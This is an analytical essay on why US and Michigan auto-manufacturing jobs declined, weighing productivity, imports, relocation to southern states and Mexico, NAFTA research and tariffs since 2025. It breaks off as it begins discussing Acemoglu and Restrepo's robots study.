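The paper covers 1997 to 2014 and uses Census Bureau factory surveys. Its job totals are lower than the payroll figures, partly because it leaves out trailers. The table shows the average yearly percent change in employment and each factor's contribution in percentage points.

| 1997-2014 | Vehicle assembly | Vehicle bodies | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in employment | −1.4 | +0.3 | −1.1 |
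| Labour productivity | −4.4 | −2.2 | −4.0 |
| Imports | −2.9 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| US consumption | +4.9 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Exports | +1.2 | 0.0 | +0.7 |

The contributions do not add up exactly because the formula is an approximation. Productivity and imports are the two negative contributions, and productivity makes up about 60 percent of their total in assembly and 65 percent in parts. These percentages are not shares of the jobs lost; in assembly, the productivity contribution is three times the actual decline in jobs, and growing demand offset most of it.

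Coffin and colleagues state that their calculation is not an analysis of causation. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write that trade seemed to matter less than "the increased use of technology and other factors that increased labor productivity". They have no measure of technology, so they cannot separate its effect from that of the other factors.

The averages also understate the decline because they are simple means of yearly percentage changes, which are too high in a volatile industry. If a workforce halves one year and doubles the next, it ends where it started, but the average change is a 25 percent increase. Assembly employment fell by about a quarter over the 17 years, which is 1.7 percent a year at a steady rate.

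### The jump in 1998

The parts data have a larger problem. The paper's table shows employment at parts makers rising 21 percent in one year, from 653,245 in 1997 to 789,565 in 1998. Parts shipments rose only 3 percent that year, while output per hour rose 5 percent. All three figures could be right only if parts prices had fallen by almost a fifth. Coffin and colleagues describe their data as consistent, but a break in the series is far more likely, since new industry codes took effect in 1997.

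If the count starts in 1998, the industry lost 33 percent of its jobs by 2014 instead of 23 percent. Parts employment fell by the equivalent of a steady 2.8 percent a year, or 2.4 percent by the paper's averaging method, instead of 1.1 percent.

The next table uses the paper's appendix data to repeat the decomposition for other periods. Over the full 17 years, the recalculated figures for parts are within half a percentage point of the published ones, so small differences between rows mean little.

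| Average yearly change | Employment | Productivity | Imports | Consumption | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts, 1998-2014 | −2.4 | −3.9 | −2.1 | +3.1 | +0.5 |
| Parts, 2000-07 | −4.5 | −4.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +0.2 |
| Vehicle assembly, 2000-07 | −3.3 | −6.7 | −2.8 | +4.2 | +1.9 |

Leaving out the 1998 jump hardly changes the contributions of productivity and imports, and does not change their ranking. It mainly reduces the contribution of consumption. At a given productivity, the formula implies that the 136,000 extra workers made extra parts and that American customers bought most of them, so the jump made demand look stronger than it was.

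Most of the lasting job loss happened between 2000 and 2007. American purchases of parts rose by $24 billion in those years and imports of parts rose by $26 billion, so foreign plants supplied all of the growth. American parts makers' shipments barely changed, from $204 billion in 2000 to $205 billion in 2007, but they employed 222,000 fewer workers in 2007.

Those figures support two explanations of the job loss. One is that productivity eliminated the jobs, because it rose while output stayed flat. The other is that productivity would have risen anyway, and imports took the extra sales that would have kept more workers employed. The identity is consistent with both, because it contains no information about what would have happened otherwise.

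### Why productivity and imports rose

Coffin and colleagues list several reasons besides robots for the rise in productivity. Carmakers rebuilt assembly plants so that one line could make several models, which kept the lines busier. They also closed older plants during the slump, and the plants that stayed open were probably more productive. When a company shuts its least efficient factory, average output per worker rises even if its other factories don't change.

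The timing of the gains suggests that such effects were large. Output per hour rose by 17 percent at parts makers and 26 percent in vehicle assembly in 2010, the first year after the crash. In 2002, the year after an earlier recession, it rose by 13 and 14 percent respectively. These two years account for almost half of the productivity contribution in parts and slightly more than half in assembly. Carmakers cannot automate that fast, so the more likely reasons are that sales recovered before companies rehired and that weak plants had closed. Part of the 2010 gain in assembly only made up for falls in 2008 and 2009. Automation could still have contributed over a longer period, for instance if companies brought back fewer people because they had installed machines in the meantime.

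Import figures are also hard to interpret because imports rise when Americans buy more of everything. Coffin and colleagues point out that American jobs tend to increase when strong US demand drives imports, and to decrease when lower foreign costs do.

Imports' share of American purchases is a better guide than the total value of imports. Between 1998 and 2014, that share rose from 33 to 45 percent for vehicles and from 20 to 36 percent for parts. If the shares had stayed at their 1998 levels, with purchases, exports and productivity as they were in 2014, the industry would have had about 122,000 more assembly and parts jobs. That is about a third of the 347,000 jobs lost in those two segments.

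This rough estimate is probably too low for parts. An imported car arrives with its parts already fitted, so an American supplier loses a sale, but the accounts for parts record that loss as lower consumption rather than as imports. But cheap imported parts may also have helped some American assembly plants stay open, a benefit the estimate doesn't include.

### The Ball State estimate

The best-known argument that productivity was the main cause covers all of manufacturing. *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (Hicks and Devaraj, 2015) used a version of the same identity for 2000 to 2010, when American factories lost 5.6 million jobs. It attributed 87.8 percent of the loss to productivity and 13.4 percent to trade, with domestic demand slightly offsetting the loss. In a popular column, Ball State University's Center for Business and Economic Research wrote that 87 percent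 of the job losses "were due to productivity gains".

Hicks and Devaraj calculated that the auto industry would have needed 1,270,690 workers to make its 2010 output at 2000 productivity. It actually employed 684,700. The difference of 585,990 jobs "not filled due to productivity" equals 93 percent of the 627,100 jobs the industry lost.

That percentage depends heavily on the data and the final year. The same calculation with the Trade Commission paper's figures for assembly and parts gives 61 percent for 2000 to 2010. The main reason for the gap is probably that Hicks and Devaraj measured output by inflation-adjusted value added (sales minus purchased inputs), which grew faster. Extending the period to 2014 raises the result to 137 percent, because sales and employment recovered while productivity stayed high. A recovery in car sales could not more than double productivity's true share of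 the cause, so the percentage does not measure that share.

Hicks and Devaraj warn that the jobs "not filled" are only an illustration, because customers would not have bought as much without higher productivity. They also tried to account for work moved abroad by subtracting changes in purchased materials from productivity. They call the adjustment imperfect, and it changed most of their results very little.

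The study's split between trade and productivity is of limited use for cars because missing data meant that motor vehicles had to be combined with aircraft, ships and other transport equipment. For this group, the study attributes 85.5 percent of the losses to productivity, 5.5 percent to trade and 9 percent to weaker demand. The US exports far more aircraft than it imports, which offsets much of the trade deficit in cars and parts in the combined figure.

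### Houseman's critique, applied to cars

Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, argues that the case for productivity as the cause of job loss rests largely on a misreading of factory statistics. The best-known part of the argument is that government statisticians count a better computer as more output. If buyers will pay 15 percent more for a faster model, 100 new machines count as 115 old ones. Measured this way, the computer industry's output has grown enormously, although the industry produces only about 13 percent of manufacturing's value added. Excluding computers, manufacturing output grew at 12 percent of the private-sector rate between 2000 and 2016.

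This can greatly distort the estimates. Hicks and Devaraj find 3.9 million computer-industry jobs "not filled due to productivity", more than five times the number the industry actually lost. Houseman calls this result absurd, because a faster computer doesn't take fewer people to build.

The computer argument undermines claims about manufacturing as a whole, but it doesn't settle how much of the job loss in the auto industry goes with productivity. Coffin and colleagues used data for that industry alone and still found large productivity gains.

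Adjusting for quality matters for cars, though less than for computers. Since the 1960s, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has adjusted new-car prices for the cost of improvements, using manufacturers' estimates. Houseman reports that between 2000 and 2007 the industry's inflation-adjusted output grew by about 3.5 percent a year while the number of vehicles built in the US fell by nearly 5 percent a year. The second figure looks too high, because common production counts of about 12.8 million vehicles in 2000 and 10.8 million in 2007 imply a fall of 2.4 percent a year. Even with the smaller fall, output per vehicle would have had to rise by about half in seven years. Better and larger vehicles probably explain much of that rise, and Houseman says offshoring and restructuring may also have contributed.

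Adjusting output for quality affects two rows of the Trade Commission table at once. Suppose a plant builds the same number of cars with the same workers, but each car counts as 3 percent more output than last year's because it is better. The table then shows consumption adding about 3 percent to employment and productivity subtracting about 3 percent, although nobody has gained or lost a job. Some of the large, opposite figures for vehicle assembly probably come from this effect. Part of the adjustment does reflect real work, because some improvements take extra labour.

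Offshoring is a bigger problem for the growth accounting, especially for parts. Suppose a supplier has two American plants, each with 100 workers. One stamps metal and sells $50 million a year, and the other makes wiring by hand and sells $10 million. If the company moves the wiring abroad, it loses half its American workers but only a sixth of its American output. Its output per American worker rises from $300,000 to $500,000 without any new machines. In the growth accounting, about three-quarters of the job loss would go with productivity and a quarter with imports, even though the move caused all of it.

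Houseman cites the economist Thomas Holmes, who looked at two large American furniture plants that had survived a wave of Asian imports. One had mechanised its finishing work and left assembly to the customer. The other was officially a maker of wood furniture but imported all of it from China. The statistics put both plants in the same industry, so Holmes could tell them apart only by looking at what each one did.

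American carmakers and suppliers moved a lot of work to Mexico in the same period, so this objection applies directly to them. The size of the effect is unknown because national productivity figures don't show which parts an industry has stopped making. Import statistics also miss much of the price drop when a buyer switches to a cheaper foreign supplier, so they understate how fast the real quantity of imports has grown.

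The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the productivity figures, also warns against reading them as a measure of technology. According to its *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), productivity reflects "the joint effects of many influences", including contract workers, management and how fully plants use their capacity.

Another objection is that Hicks and Devaraj start in 2000 and ignore earlier productivity growth. The economist Douglas Campbell (2017), who raises it in *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America*, a blog post named after the Ball State report, estimates that factory employment would have grown by 60 percent between 1987 and 2000 if productivity had not changed. Factories did not cut jobs on a large scale in those years, so steady productivity growth alone cannot explain why they did so later.

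This fits vehicle assembly fairly well. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing*, output per hour grew by 4.0 percent a year between 1987 and 1999 and by 4.2 percent between 1999 and 2007. Because productivity dipped in 2000, splitting the period there instead would make growth appear to accelerate sharply, from 2.8 to 6.5 percent. Yet national auto employment rose during the 1990s and fell sharply after 2000, so the biggest change was in the growth of American plants' sales relative to productivity. The point is somewhat weaker for parts, where growth in output per hour rose from 4.0 percent a year in 1997-2000 to 4.8 percent in 2000-07.

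Houseman also reviews research that tries to identify causes directly. She concludes that trade was a major factor in the collapse of factory employment after 2000, and that there is little evidence that automation was. One study she reviews, by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, linked a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports.

That finding is hard to apply to cars. Chinese sales of auto parts to the US grew from $300 million in 1997 to over $12 billion in 2014, but that was only about 11 percent of American parts imports. Mexico was the largest foreign supplier of both vehicles and parts. Evidence on textile or furniture jobs lost to China is therefore little help in estimating how many auto jobs were lost to trade.

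Houseman accepts that automation may well have contributed to job losses in the auto industry, but objects to using decompositions to measure how much. That objection is valid for cars, but it doesn't show that automation's effect was small. If robots cut the labour needed for a given job, the saving would also appear in the productivity row, combined with everything else that row measures.

### What has happened since 2014

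More recent data make it even harder to treat productivity as a stand-in for automation. Output per hour in vehicle assembly almost exactly doubled between 1997 and 2015, then fell 18 percent by 2024. Under the identity, that fall counts as adding jobs in assembly plants, even though carmakers were still installing robots.

Vehicle assembly plants added labour faster than capital between 2017 and 2023. Total hours worked rose 30 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Manufacturing*. The bureau's *Capital Intensity for Manufacturing* shows that capital per hour worked fell 16 percent, which implies that total capital in use grew by about 8 percent. This measure includes buildings, inventories and intellectual property as well as machines, so it cannot show how many tasks robots took over.

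The latest productivity figures compare 2019 with 2025, using steady yearly rates:

| 2019-25, percent a year | Output | Productivity | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle assembly | +3.0 | +0.3 | +2.7 |
| Parts | −0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |

In vehicle assembly, almost all the extra output came from extra hours of work. Parts makers cut their hours about 13 percent over the six years, and more than four-fifths of the cut went with higher productivity. In 2025 alone, their hours fell 6.9 percent, while output fell 2.7 percent and productivity rose 4.6 percent.

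Parts makers are therefore the segment where automation could plausibly be reducing employment now, but also the one where offshoring and plant closures can most easily raise measured productivity. These figures don't separate imports from weak demand, so they don't show why American parts makers' output fell while assembly plants produced more.

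## How many of Michigan's auto jobs moved to other places?

In 1992 General Motors chose Arlington, Texas, over Willow Run, Michigan, for an assembly plant. Michigan lost the work, but national auto employment stayed about the same because Texans did it instead. Relocation within the US therefore explains none of the fall in national auto employment, although it may explain a large part of the fall in Michigan. Higher productivity, imports and weak sales can reduce employment both in Michigan and nationally.

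Companies seldom relocate a plant. More often, a Detroit company closes a factory because it is selling fewer cars, while a competitor hires people in Tennessee to build cars customers now prefer.

### Michigan's shrinking share

Michigan Future's figures give a first estimate. Vehicle assembly employed 93,000 people in Michigan at the end of 1990, 37.4 percent of the national total, and 47,000 at the end of 2021, or 17.9 percent. These shares imply that national assembly employment rose slightly, from about 249,000 to 263,000, while Michigan's fell by about half. If the state had kept its 1990 share, it would have had about 98,000 assembly jobs in 2021, slightly more than in 1990.

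The table repeats the calculation for parts and updates both calculations to autumn 2026. It uses official payroll counts from October for Michigan and from September for the US.

| | Michigan jobs | US jobs | Michigan's share | Michigan jobs at its 1990 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, 1990 | 93,000 | 249,000 | 37.4% | 93,000 |
| Assembly, 2021 | 47,000 | 263,000 | 17.9% | 98,000 |
| Assembly, 2026 | 47,200 | 298,800 | 15.8% | 112,000 |
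| Parts, 1990 | 189,000 | 727,000 | 26.0% | 189,000 |
| Parts, 2021 | 123,000 | 537,000 | 22.9% | 140,000 |
| Parts, 2026 | 111,000 | 514,000 | 21.6% | 134,000 |

Parts makers cut jobs across the country, and Michigan's share of US parts jobs fell by only a few percentage points. Of the 66,000 parts jobs the state lost between 1990 and 2021, about 49,000 were due to the national decline and 17,000 to the state's falling share. But for assembly and parts together, Michigan's falling share of US jobs accounts for about 60 percent of the jobs lost.

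Michigan Future's numbers come from employers' unemployment-insurance records, and the separate payroll survey closely matches them. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics series, Michigan's assembly employment fell from an average of 91,300 in 1990 to 44,200 in 2021, and parts employment fell from 191,000 to 120,500.

The balance is different when counting from 2000. Michigan has lost 156,800 auto jobs since then, about 45 percent because its share of the national industry's jobs fell and 55 percent because the industry shrank nationally. All of the national decline was in parts manufacturing.

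Sources give Michigan's current share of US auto jobs as either about 16 percent or about 19 percent. The lower figure usually comes from dividing Michigan's assembly and parts jobs by a national total that also includes jobs making vehicle bodies and trailers. According to the state's economic development agency, MEDC (2026), the share reached as high as 21.8 percent before the pandemic and has been below 20 percent since October 2023.

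### What the calculation hides

In assembly plants, growing demand roughly offset carmakers' labour savings, and the share calculation shows only the net result. It can even count jobs lost to machines as jobs that moved elsewhere.

Suppose the country builds 10 million vehicles a year with 250,000 assembly workers, and Michigan builds 37 percent of them with 92,500 of those workers. New machinery then cuts the labour needed per vehicle by a fifth everywhere. Sales grow by a quarter, and new plants in the South build all the extra vehicles. The country still has 250,000 assembly workers. Michigan builds as many vehicles as before but needs only 74,000 workers, so its share of the jobs falls to just under 30 percent. The calculation attributes all 18,500 lost jobs to relocation, although no production left the state.

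That answer is partly right, because Michigan would have kept those jobs if it had won its share of the new plants. Both causes were necessary for the loss, and which one we blame depends on what we assume would have stayed the same.

Michigan's plants may also have raised their productivity faster than plants elsewhere. Some of the fall in the state's share of assembly jobs probably came from the Detroit Three's efforts to catch up with Japanese carmakers in labor hours per vehicle.

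Production did move, however. The Chicago Fed's *Caution Ahead* (2005) reports that the Seventh District, a Federal Reserve region that includes Michigan and Indiana, built between 45 and 50 percent of American passenger cars from 1997 to 2003. The share fell to 31.7 percent in August 2004. A single month can be unusual, and the figure leaves out pickups and SUVs. But because the share counts cars rather than workers, a change in labour per car cannot explain the drop.

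### Fewer customers for the Detroit Three

Michigan's auto job losses have tracked the Detroit Three's falling share of the US market. In the 1950s the three companies sold more than 90 percent of the vehicles Americans bought. Their share was 73.2 percent in 1995, 58.7 percent in December 2004, and 51 percent for all of 2007. It has since fallen to roughly 40 percent.

The Chicago Fed estimates that the US market share Detroit's carmakers lost between 1995 and 2004 was equivalent to the output of about ten assembly plants. They lost 14 percentage points. Americans bought about 15 million vehicles a year in the late 1990s, so that share equals about 2.1 million vehicles, and an efficient plant builds around 200,000 a year. By early 2005 the carmakers had closed four plants in the US and Canada and planned to close another four within a year. Total sales had grown in the meantime, which offset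 part of the loss.

The effect on national employment depends on who won those customers. According to the Chicago Fed's *Michigan Auto Woes* (2005), the Detroit Three's share of sales fell by 7 percentage points between 2000 and August 2005, while imports gained 3 points and transplants gained 4. Klier's *Determinants of supplier plant location* also finds that transplants took most of the share Detroit lost in those years. The country loses jobs when sales go to imports, as in the national figures of the previous section, but it loses few when a car is built in Kentucky instead of Michigan.

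Klier and McMillen (2006) calculate that transplants had captured 23 percent of US light vehicle sales since the early 1980s. Almost none of the transplants' production was in Michigan. In 2005 the state had 17 Detroit Three assembly plants and one transplant, a Mazda factory that Ford partly owned.

### South along the interstates

The economist Thomas Klier and the geographer James Rubenstein mapped several thousand parts plants for a book that they summarise in the Chicago Fed's *Who Really Made Your Car?* (2008). They found more than three-quarters of the industry's jobs and facilities in "auto alley", a corridor between the Great Lakes and the Gulf of Mexico along interstate highways I-65 and I-75. The corridor produced nearly 90 percent of US light vehicles in 2013, according to Klier and Rubenstein (2015).

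The industry moved into auto alley and southward within it, for different reasons. Finished vehicles are bulky, fragile and expensive to ship, so carmakers wanted to build them near the centre of the country. In 1979 the US had 34 assembly plants in auto alley and 21 elsewhere. By 2008 it had 43 in auto alley and seven elsewhere. The move into auto alley hurt places such as California and New England, while Michigan was in the favoured region.

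The auto industry's move south hurt Michigan. Six southern states, including Kentucky, Tennessee and Alabama, had 7.5 percent of the country's auto jobs in 1979 and 15 percent in 2003. The number of assembly plants in the South grew from five to 13 between 1979 and 2008. Klier and Rubenstein attribute the move mainly to lower wages and weaker unions. In the 1980s, 90 percent of the industry's production workers belonged to a union, but by 2006 only a third of supplier plants were unionized.

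Wages made up less than a fifth of the gap in hourly labour costs between Ford and the transplants in 2005, according to figures from the Economic Policy Institute. Ford paid $27.41 an hour and the transplants $23.79, but with benefits, pensions and retirees' health care included, the costs were $64.88 and $44.33. Much of the rest of the gap came from Ford's age, since a company that has just opened its first American factory has few retirees. Ford would still have owed its pensions if it had moved a plant from Michigan to Tennessee, so this part of the gap was an advantage of being a newer company more than of being in the South. By 2010, after union concessions and a new fund for retirees' health care, the total gap had narrowed to $6 an hour.

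The effect of state labour law is harder to assess. *Michigan keeps losing share of US auto jobs* (Hope, 2026) cites a claim that the share of auto manufacturing in "right-to-work" states, where workers need not pay a union to keep a job, rose from 24.4 percent in 2004 to 72.2 percent after Indiana and Michigan adopted such laws. That increase greatly overstates how many factories moved, because every existing plant in Indiana and Michigan changed category without moving. Michigan repealed its law in 2023.

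Hope's article also reports that Michigan gave out nearly $23 billion in subsidies, mostly to the auto sector, without stopping the decline. The figures do not show how many plants would have left without the money. Over the whole period from 2009 to 2025, auto employment grew almost as much in Michigan (44 percent) as it did nationally (46 percent), which suggests that most of the state's losses came before 2009.

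Parts makers have been slower to leave Michigan than assembly plants. Carmakers keep little stock, so about three-quarters of a typical assembly plant's suppliers are within a day's drive, or roughly 450 miles. Only a few, such as the seat maker, need to be within an hour. A supplier near Detroit can therefore still serve factories in Ohio, Indiana and much of Kentucky. Because suppliers can be this far away, most of the supplier jobs that follow a new plant go to other towns, often in other states, which weakens the case for subsidies of more than $100,000 per assembly job.

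### The losses of 2000 to 2005

The early 2000s are the best period for comparing Michigan with its competitors, because Michigan lost many jobs while national vehicle production was fairly steady. The Chicago Fed's February 2005 study used official employment data and a count of workers in individual factories. The last two rows below come from the factory count.

| Change in jobs, 2000-03 | Michigan | States other than Michigan, Indiana and Ohio | US |
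|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicle assembly | −15.2% | −3.3% | −8.2% |
| All parts | −20.4% | −13.5% | −15.7% |
| Light vehicle assembly plants | −10.1% | +0.3% | −2.1% |
| Carmakers' own parts plants | −22.9% | −33.1% | −25.5% |

The assembly figures are consistent with jobs moving south. Detroit Three assembly plants cut jobs, while foreign companies added jobs, mostly outside the old auto states.

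Relocation explains less of the job loss in parts, which was much larger than the loss in assembly. Parts employment also fell by 13.5 percent in the states thought to be taking Michigan's work. If Michigan's assembly and parts jobs together had declined at the same rate as in those states, Michigan would still have lost 34,000 of the 60,000 jobs that disappeared. Parts plants owned by carmakers, such as engine and stamping plants, lost a larger share of their jobs outside the three core states than in Michigan.

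Those company-owned plants provide rare evidence of how jobs were lost. They lost 35,000 jobs in three years, more than a quarter of their total. Some of the plants had only changed owners and probably kept operating under an independent supplier. Without those plants, the loss was about 26,000 jobs, or 19 percent. Closures accounted for 28 percent of this smaller loss, and cuts at plants that stayed open accounted for the other 72 percent.

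About 19,000 jobs therefore disappeared from factories that had neither closed nor moved. The Chicago Fed attributes these cuts to higher productivity and to outsourcing, often to suppliers with plants abroad, but has no data to separate the two. Job losses from automation are most likely to be among these cuts, where they are also hardest to identify. No comparable count exists for independent suppliers, which employed far more people.

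The October 2005 article extends the comparison to July of that year and finds much larger losses. Michigan had lost 42 percent of its assembly jobs since 2000, compared with 14 percent outside the three core states, and 34 percent of its parts jobs, compared with 19 percent in the rest of the country. Ohio's assembly employment had fallen by a quarter, while Indiana's had risen by a third.

The 42 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the loss of 15 percent by 2003, because about 25,000 assembly jobs would have had to disappear in under two years. Current official data show a fall of about 45 percent by 2007, so the article was right that employment fell but may have dated the fall too early. Some of the apparent loss may also have come from reclassification. Michigan had 94,300 assembly workers in 2000 according to official statistics, but the state's light vehicle assembly plants employed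 only 42,300 according to the factory count. Many of the others may have worked in offices or other kinds of factory, and moving them to a different industry code would appear in the data as a loss of assembly jobs.

Even after these losses, Michigan depended on the auto industry more than any other state did. Parts manufacturing's share of jobs in Michigan was 7.6 times its national share in 2001 and still 7.0 times in 2005, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A given percentage cut in auto employment therefore did far more harm to Michigan's economy than to the nation's.

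### Mexico, Canada and China

Mexico was already building cars for its own market when the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the US, Canada and Mexico took effect in 1994. *Mexico's Growing Role in the Auto Industry Under NAFTA* (2017), published by the Chicago Fed, reports that in 1993 Mexico required carmakers to export $1.75 worth of vehicles for every dollar's worth they imported. NAFTA phased out such rules by 2004, so companies could plan production for the whole continent and build a model in whichever country suited them. Chrysler, for example, built its PT Cruiser only in Toluca, Mexico.

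Mexico's share of North American light vehicle production rose from 6.2 percent in 1995 to 19.5 percent in 2016, while the US share fell from 78 to 67 percent. Between 2007 and 2014, Mexican wages averaged about a fifth of American wages in assembly and an eighth in parts production. Mexico accounted for over 90 percent of the growth in North American production between 1995 and 2016, but about half of the growth since 1990 and only a fifth between 2010 and 2016, so its apparent importance depends heavily on the years chosen.

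The Detroit Three accounted for 36 percent of the increase in Mexican vehicle production between 1995 and 2016, or about 900,000 vehicles a year. Nissan, Volkswagen and other foreign companies accounted for the rest, and few of them had factories in Michigan that they could have closed.

Those 900,000 vehicles give a rough upper estimate of how many assembly jobs the Detroit Three moved to Mexico. American assembly plants have employed between 17 and 28 people per 1,000 vehicles since 2000. If every additional vehicle had replaced one built in the US, the country would have lost about 15,000 to 26,000 assembly jobs. Even if half of those jobs had been in Michigan, they would account for at most 13,000 of the 46,000 assembly jobs the state lost between 1990 and 2021. The true number is probably lower, because some of the vehicles went to Mexican buyers or to other countries. The incentive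 to move parts production is stronger, since the wage gap is wider and parts such as wiring and seat covers are cheap to ship, but vehicle counts can't be used to estimate how many parts jobs moved.

The Economic Policy Institute reports that in union negotiations between 2007 and 2011, carmakers agreed to put some jobs intended for Mexico in American plants instead.

The best studies of NAFTA's local effects say surprisingly little about Michigan. Hakobyan and McLaren (2016), in *Looking for Local Labor Market Effects of NAFTA*, examined wages in the censuses of 1990 and 2000. They scored each area's vulnerability by averaging the American tariffs that had protected its industries from Mexican competition:

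vulnerability = sum of (workers × Mexico's advantage × tariff) ÷ sum of (workers × Mexico's advantage)

The sums cover the area's industries. Mexico's advantage in a product is its share of world exports of that product divided by its share of all world exports. In an invented example, a town has 1,000 clothing workers and 1,000 car workers. If Mexico's advantage is 2 in clothing and 1 in cars, and the tariffs are 10 and 2.5 percent, the town's score is (2,000 × 10 + 1,000 × 2.5) ÷ 3,000, or 7.5 percent. A town with only car workers would score 2.5 percent.

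In the working-paper version, McLaren and Hakobyan (2010) used records for 10.3 million workers in 543 areas. Over the decade, wages of high-school dropouts grew up to 8 percentage points less in the most vulnerable areas than in areas without protection. In the most exposed industries, the shortfall was 16 points. College graduates were hardly affected. The most vulnerable areas were mainly in the Carolinas and southern Virginia, where many people made textiles, clothing or furniture.

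*Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2024) used a similar score but followed county employment year by year. Employment in vulnerable counties kept pace with other counties before 1994 and then fell behind. In a 2022 draft, Choi and colleagues estimate that by 2000 the most exposed quarter of counties had lost about 4 to 7 percent of their jobs relative to the least exposed quarter. The result changed little when they controlled for Chinese imports. The most exposed industries were again textiles, clothing, shoes and leather.

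Neither study rules out job losses from NAFTA at Michigan's car plants. The normal American tariff on passenger cars was only 2.5 percent, and the important change for the industry was the end of Mexico's own restrictions, so a score based on American tariffs largely misses NAFTA's effect on the industry. Choi and colleagues' preferred method also compares counties within the same state, which leaves out any loss that affected Michigan as a whole.

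A preliminary follow-up, *Local-Labor-Market Effects of NAFTA* (Hakobyan and McLaren, 2018), addresses part of this gap by examining Mexico's tariff cuts on American goods. These cuts should have helped American exporters, but blue-collar wages grew more slowly in the affected industries and places. One possible reason is that the cuts made it cheaper for companies to ship American parts to Mexico for assembly, which would fit the car industry well.

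Chinese parts imports were too small and came too late to explain much of Michigan's job loss before the financial crisis. They made up 4.1 percent of American parts imports in 2003 and just under 9 percent in 2007. Klier and Rubenstein point out that many imported parts are engines and transmissions from high-wage countries such as Canada and Japan. Michigan specialises in those products, so skilled foreign workers may have been a greater threat to its factories than low-wage ones.

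### Engineers and office workers

Michigan kept more of the industry's engineering and management than of its production. Household survey figures from the Chicago Fed make it possible to estimate the split in 2012:

| Auto industry jobs, 2012 | Michigan | Rest of the US | Michigan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 58,000 | 43,000 | 57% |
| Office | 63,000 | 128,000 | 33% |
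| Production and other | 141,000 | 540,000 | 21% |

In 1970 Michigan had 28,000 auto research and development jobs. That number had doubled by 2012, while all other auto employment in the state fell from over 400,000 to about 204,000. Design offices benefit more from being near other engineers than from being near an assembly line, and even foreign companies opened laboratories near Detroit. In 2005 about half of the 150 largest suppliers had their headquarters there.

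Michigan also lost about a third of its research and development jobs between 2001, when they peaked at 90,000, and 2012. The state's share of these jobs had declined from roughly four-fifths in 1970, as other states built up their own engineering centres from almost nothing.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Michigan State Facts* lists 20,964 employees at Ford's campus in Dearborn, next to Detroit, and 4,300 at the company's truck plant in the same city. The growth of such campuses supported Michigan's economy, but assembly workers who lost their jobs could rarely move into engineering jobs.

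### Tariffs since 2025

The Trump administration has raised tariffs on imported vehicles and parts since early 2025, partly to bring factories back. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Michigan Tariff Impact* (2026) estimates that the average tariff on cars and trucks entering Michigan rose from 1.0 percent in 2024 to 12.4 percent in the year to June 2026, while the average on parts rose from 2.3 to 9.1 percent. The foundation opposes the tariffs, but its estimates are a useful guide to their size.

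Tariffs on finished vehicles encourage companies to build them in the US, but tariffs on parts and steel discourage it by raising American factories' costs. Almost two-thirds of the additional tariffs on Michigan's imports fell on materials, parts and equipment that manufacturers use.

A tariff also does not determine which state gets a returning plant. If 10,000 assembly jobs came back from abroad and Michigan received its current share, it would gain about 1,600. Most of the rest would go to the states where Michigan's auto work has been moving for 40 years.

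Bureau of Labor Statistics data so far show no large return of jobs. Nationally, the industry added 9,900 jobs, or about 1 percent, in the year to October 2026. Michigan's assembly employment fell from 48,300 in 2024 to 44,900 in 2025 and has since recovered to 47,200. Its parts employment fell from 118,000 to 111,700 over the same two years. According to MEDC (2026), the state had 500 more assembly jobs in June 2026 than a year earlier but 4,000 fewer parts jobs. MEDC expects trade uncertainty over metals and semiconductors to keep hurting suppliers.

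These figures cannot measure the tariffs' effect, because electric vehicle sales and other conditions changed at the same time. New factories also take years to plan and build. Political claims about the tariffs already go beyond the evidence. According to The Vindicator's *Tariffs help autoworkers, GM, Trump touts in Mich* (2026), President Trump said on a visit to Michigan in July 2026 that his policies had revived the industry, while many businesses said that the tariffs had hurt the state. Kalmowitz (2026), in *Trump Hasn't Brought Back The Auto Manufacturing Jobs He Promised*, blames automation and artificial intelligence for the missing jobs. That may prove true of future plants, but it does not explain the slow start, because assembly plants have recently added working hours about as fast as output.

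A proposed 50 percent tariff on Canadian vehicles and parts from 2027 would put more strain on Michigan, because suppliers in Michigan and Ontario serve many of the same assembly lines. *Trump's 50% Canada tariff threat rattles Michigan auto makers and workers* (Shaykhet, 2026) reports that workers and a wheel manufacturer near Detroit fear the tariff will lead to job losses.

The University of Michigan's *2026 Auto Workforce Transition Report* (2026) projects that the state's auto employment will stay roughly stable, with a gain of over 13,000 vehicle manufacturing jobs by 2030 offsetting losses at suppliers of engine parts. It bases this partly on the more than $14 billion that carmakers have invested since 2022. Some of that investment came before the new tariffs, so the tariffs cannot explain all of it. In the short run, however, some employers are cutting jobs, and CBS News' *More than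 1,200 automotive layoffs listed in upcoming Michigan WARN Act notices* reported in December 2026 on the latest cuts they had announced to the state.

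## What do comparisons between local labour markets say that robots did?

National totals reflect everything that raises productivity, not only robots, and Michigan's falling share of auto jobs also reflects relocation. Comparing places is another way to estimate the effect of robots on jobs. Between the early 1990s and 2007, robots spread quickly in a few industries, which employed many more workers in some towns than in others. If robots eliminate more jobs than they create, employment in the towns with more of these workers should have fallen relative to other towns.

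The best-known comparison is *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 percent, relative to other zones. The estimate covers all private employment in an area, including jobs in shops and on building sites, so it is not a count of the factory jobs that robots took over.

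### How robots can destroy jobs and create them

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, an industry makes its product by completing a list of tasks. For a car body, the list might include lifting panels, welding them, sealing the seams and repairing flaws. Robots can do some of these tasks, and only people can do the rest. When robotics improves, robots can do another task, and companies automate it if a robot is cheaper than a worker.

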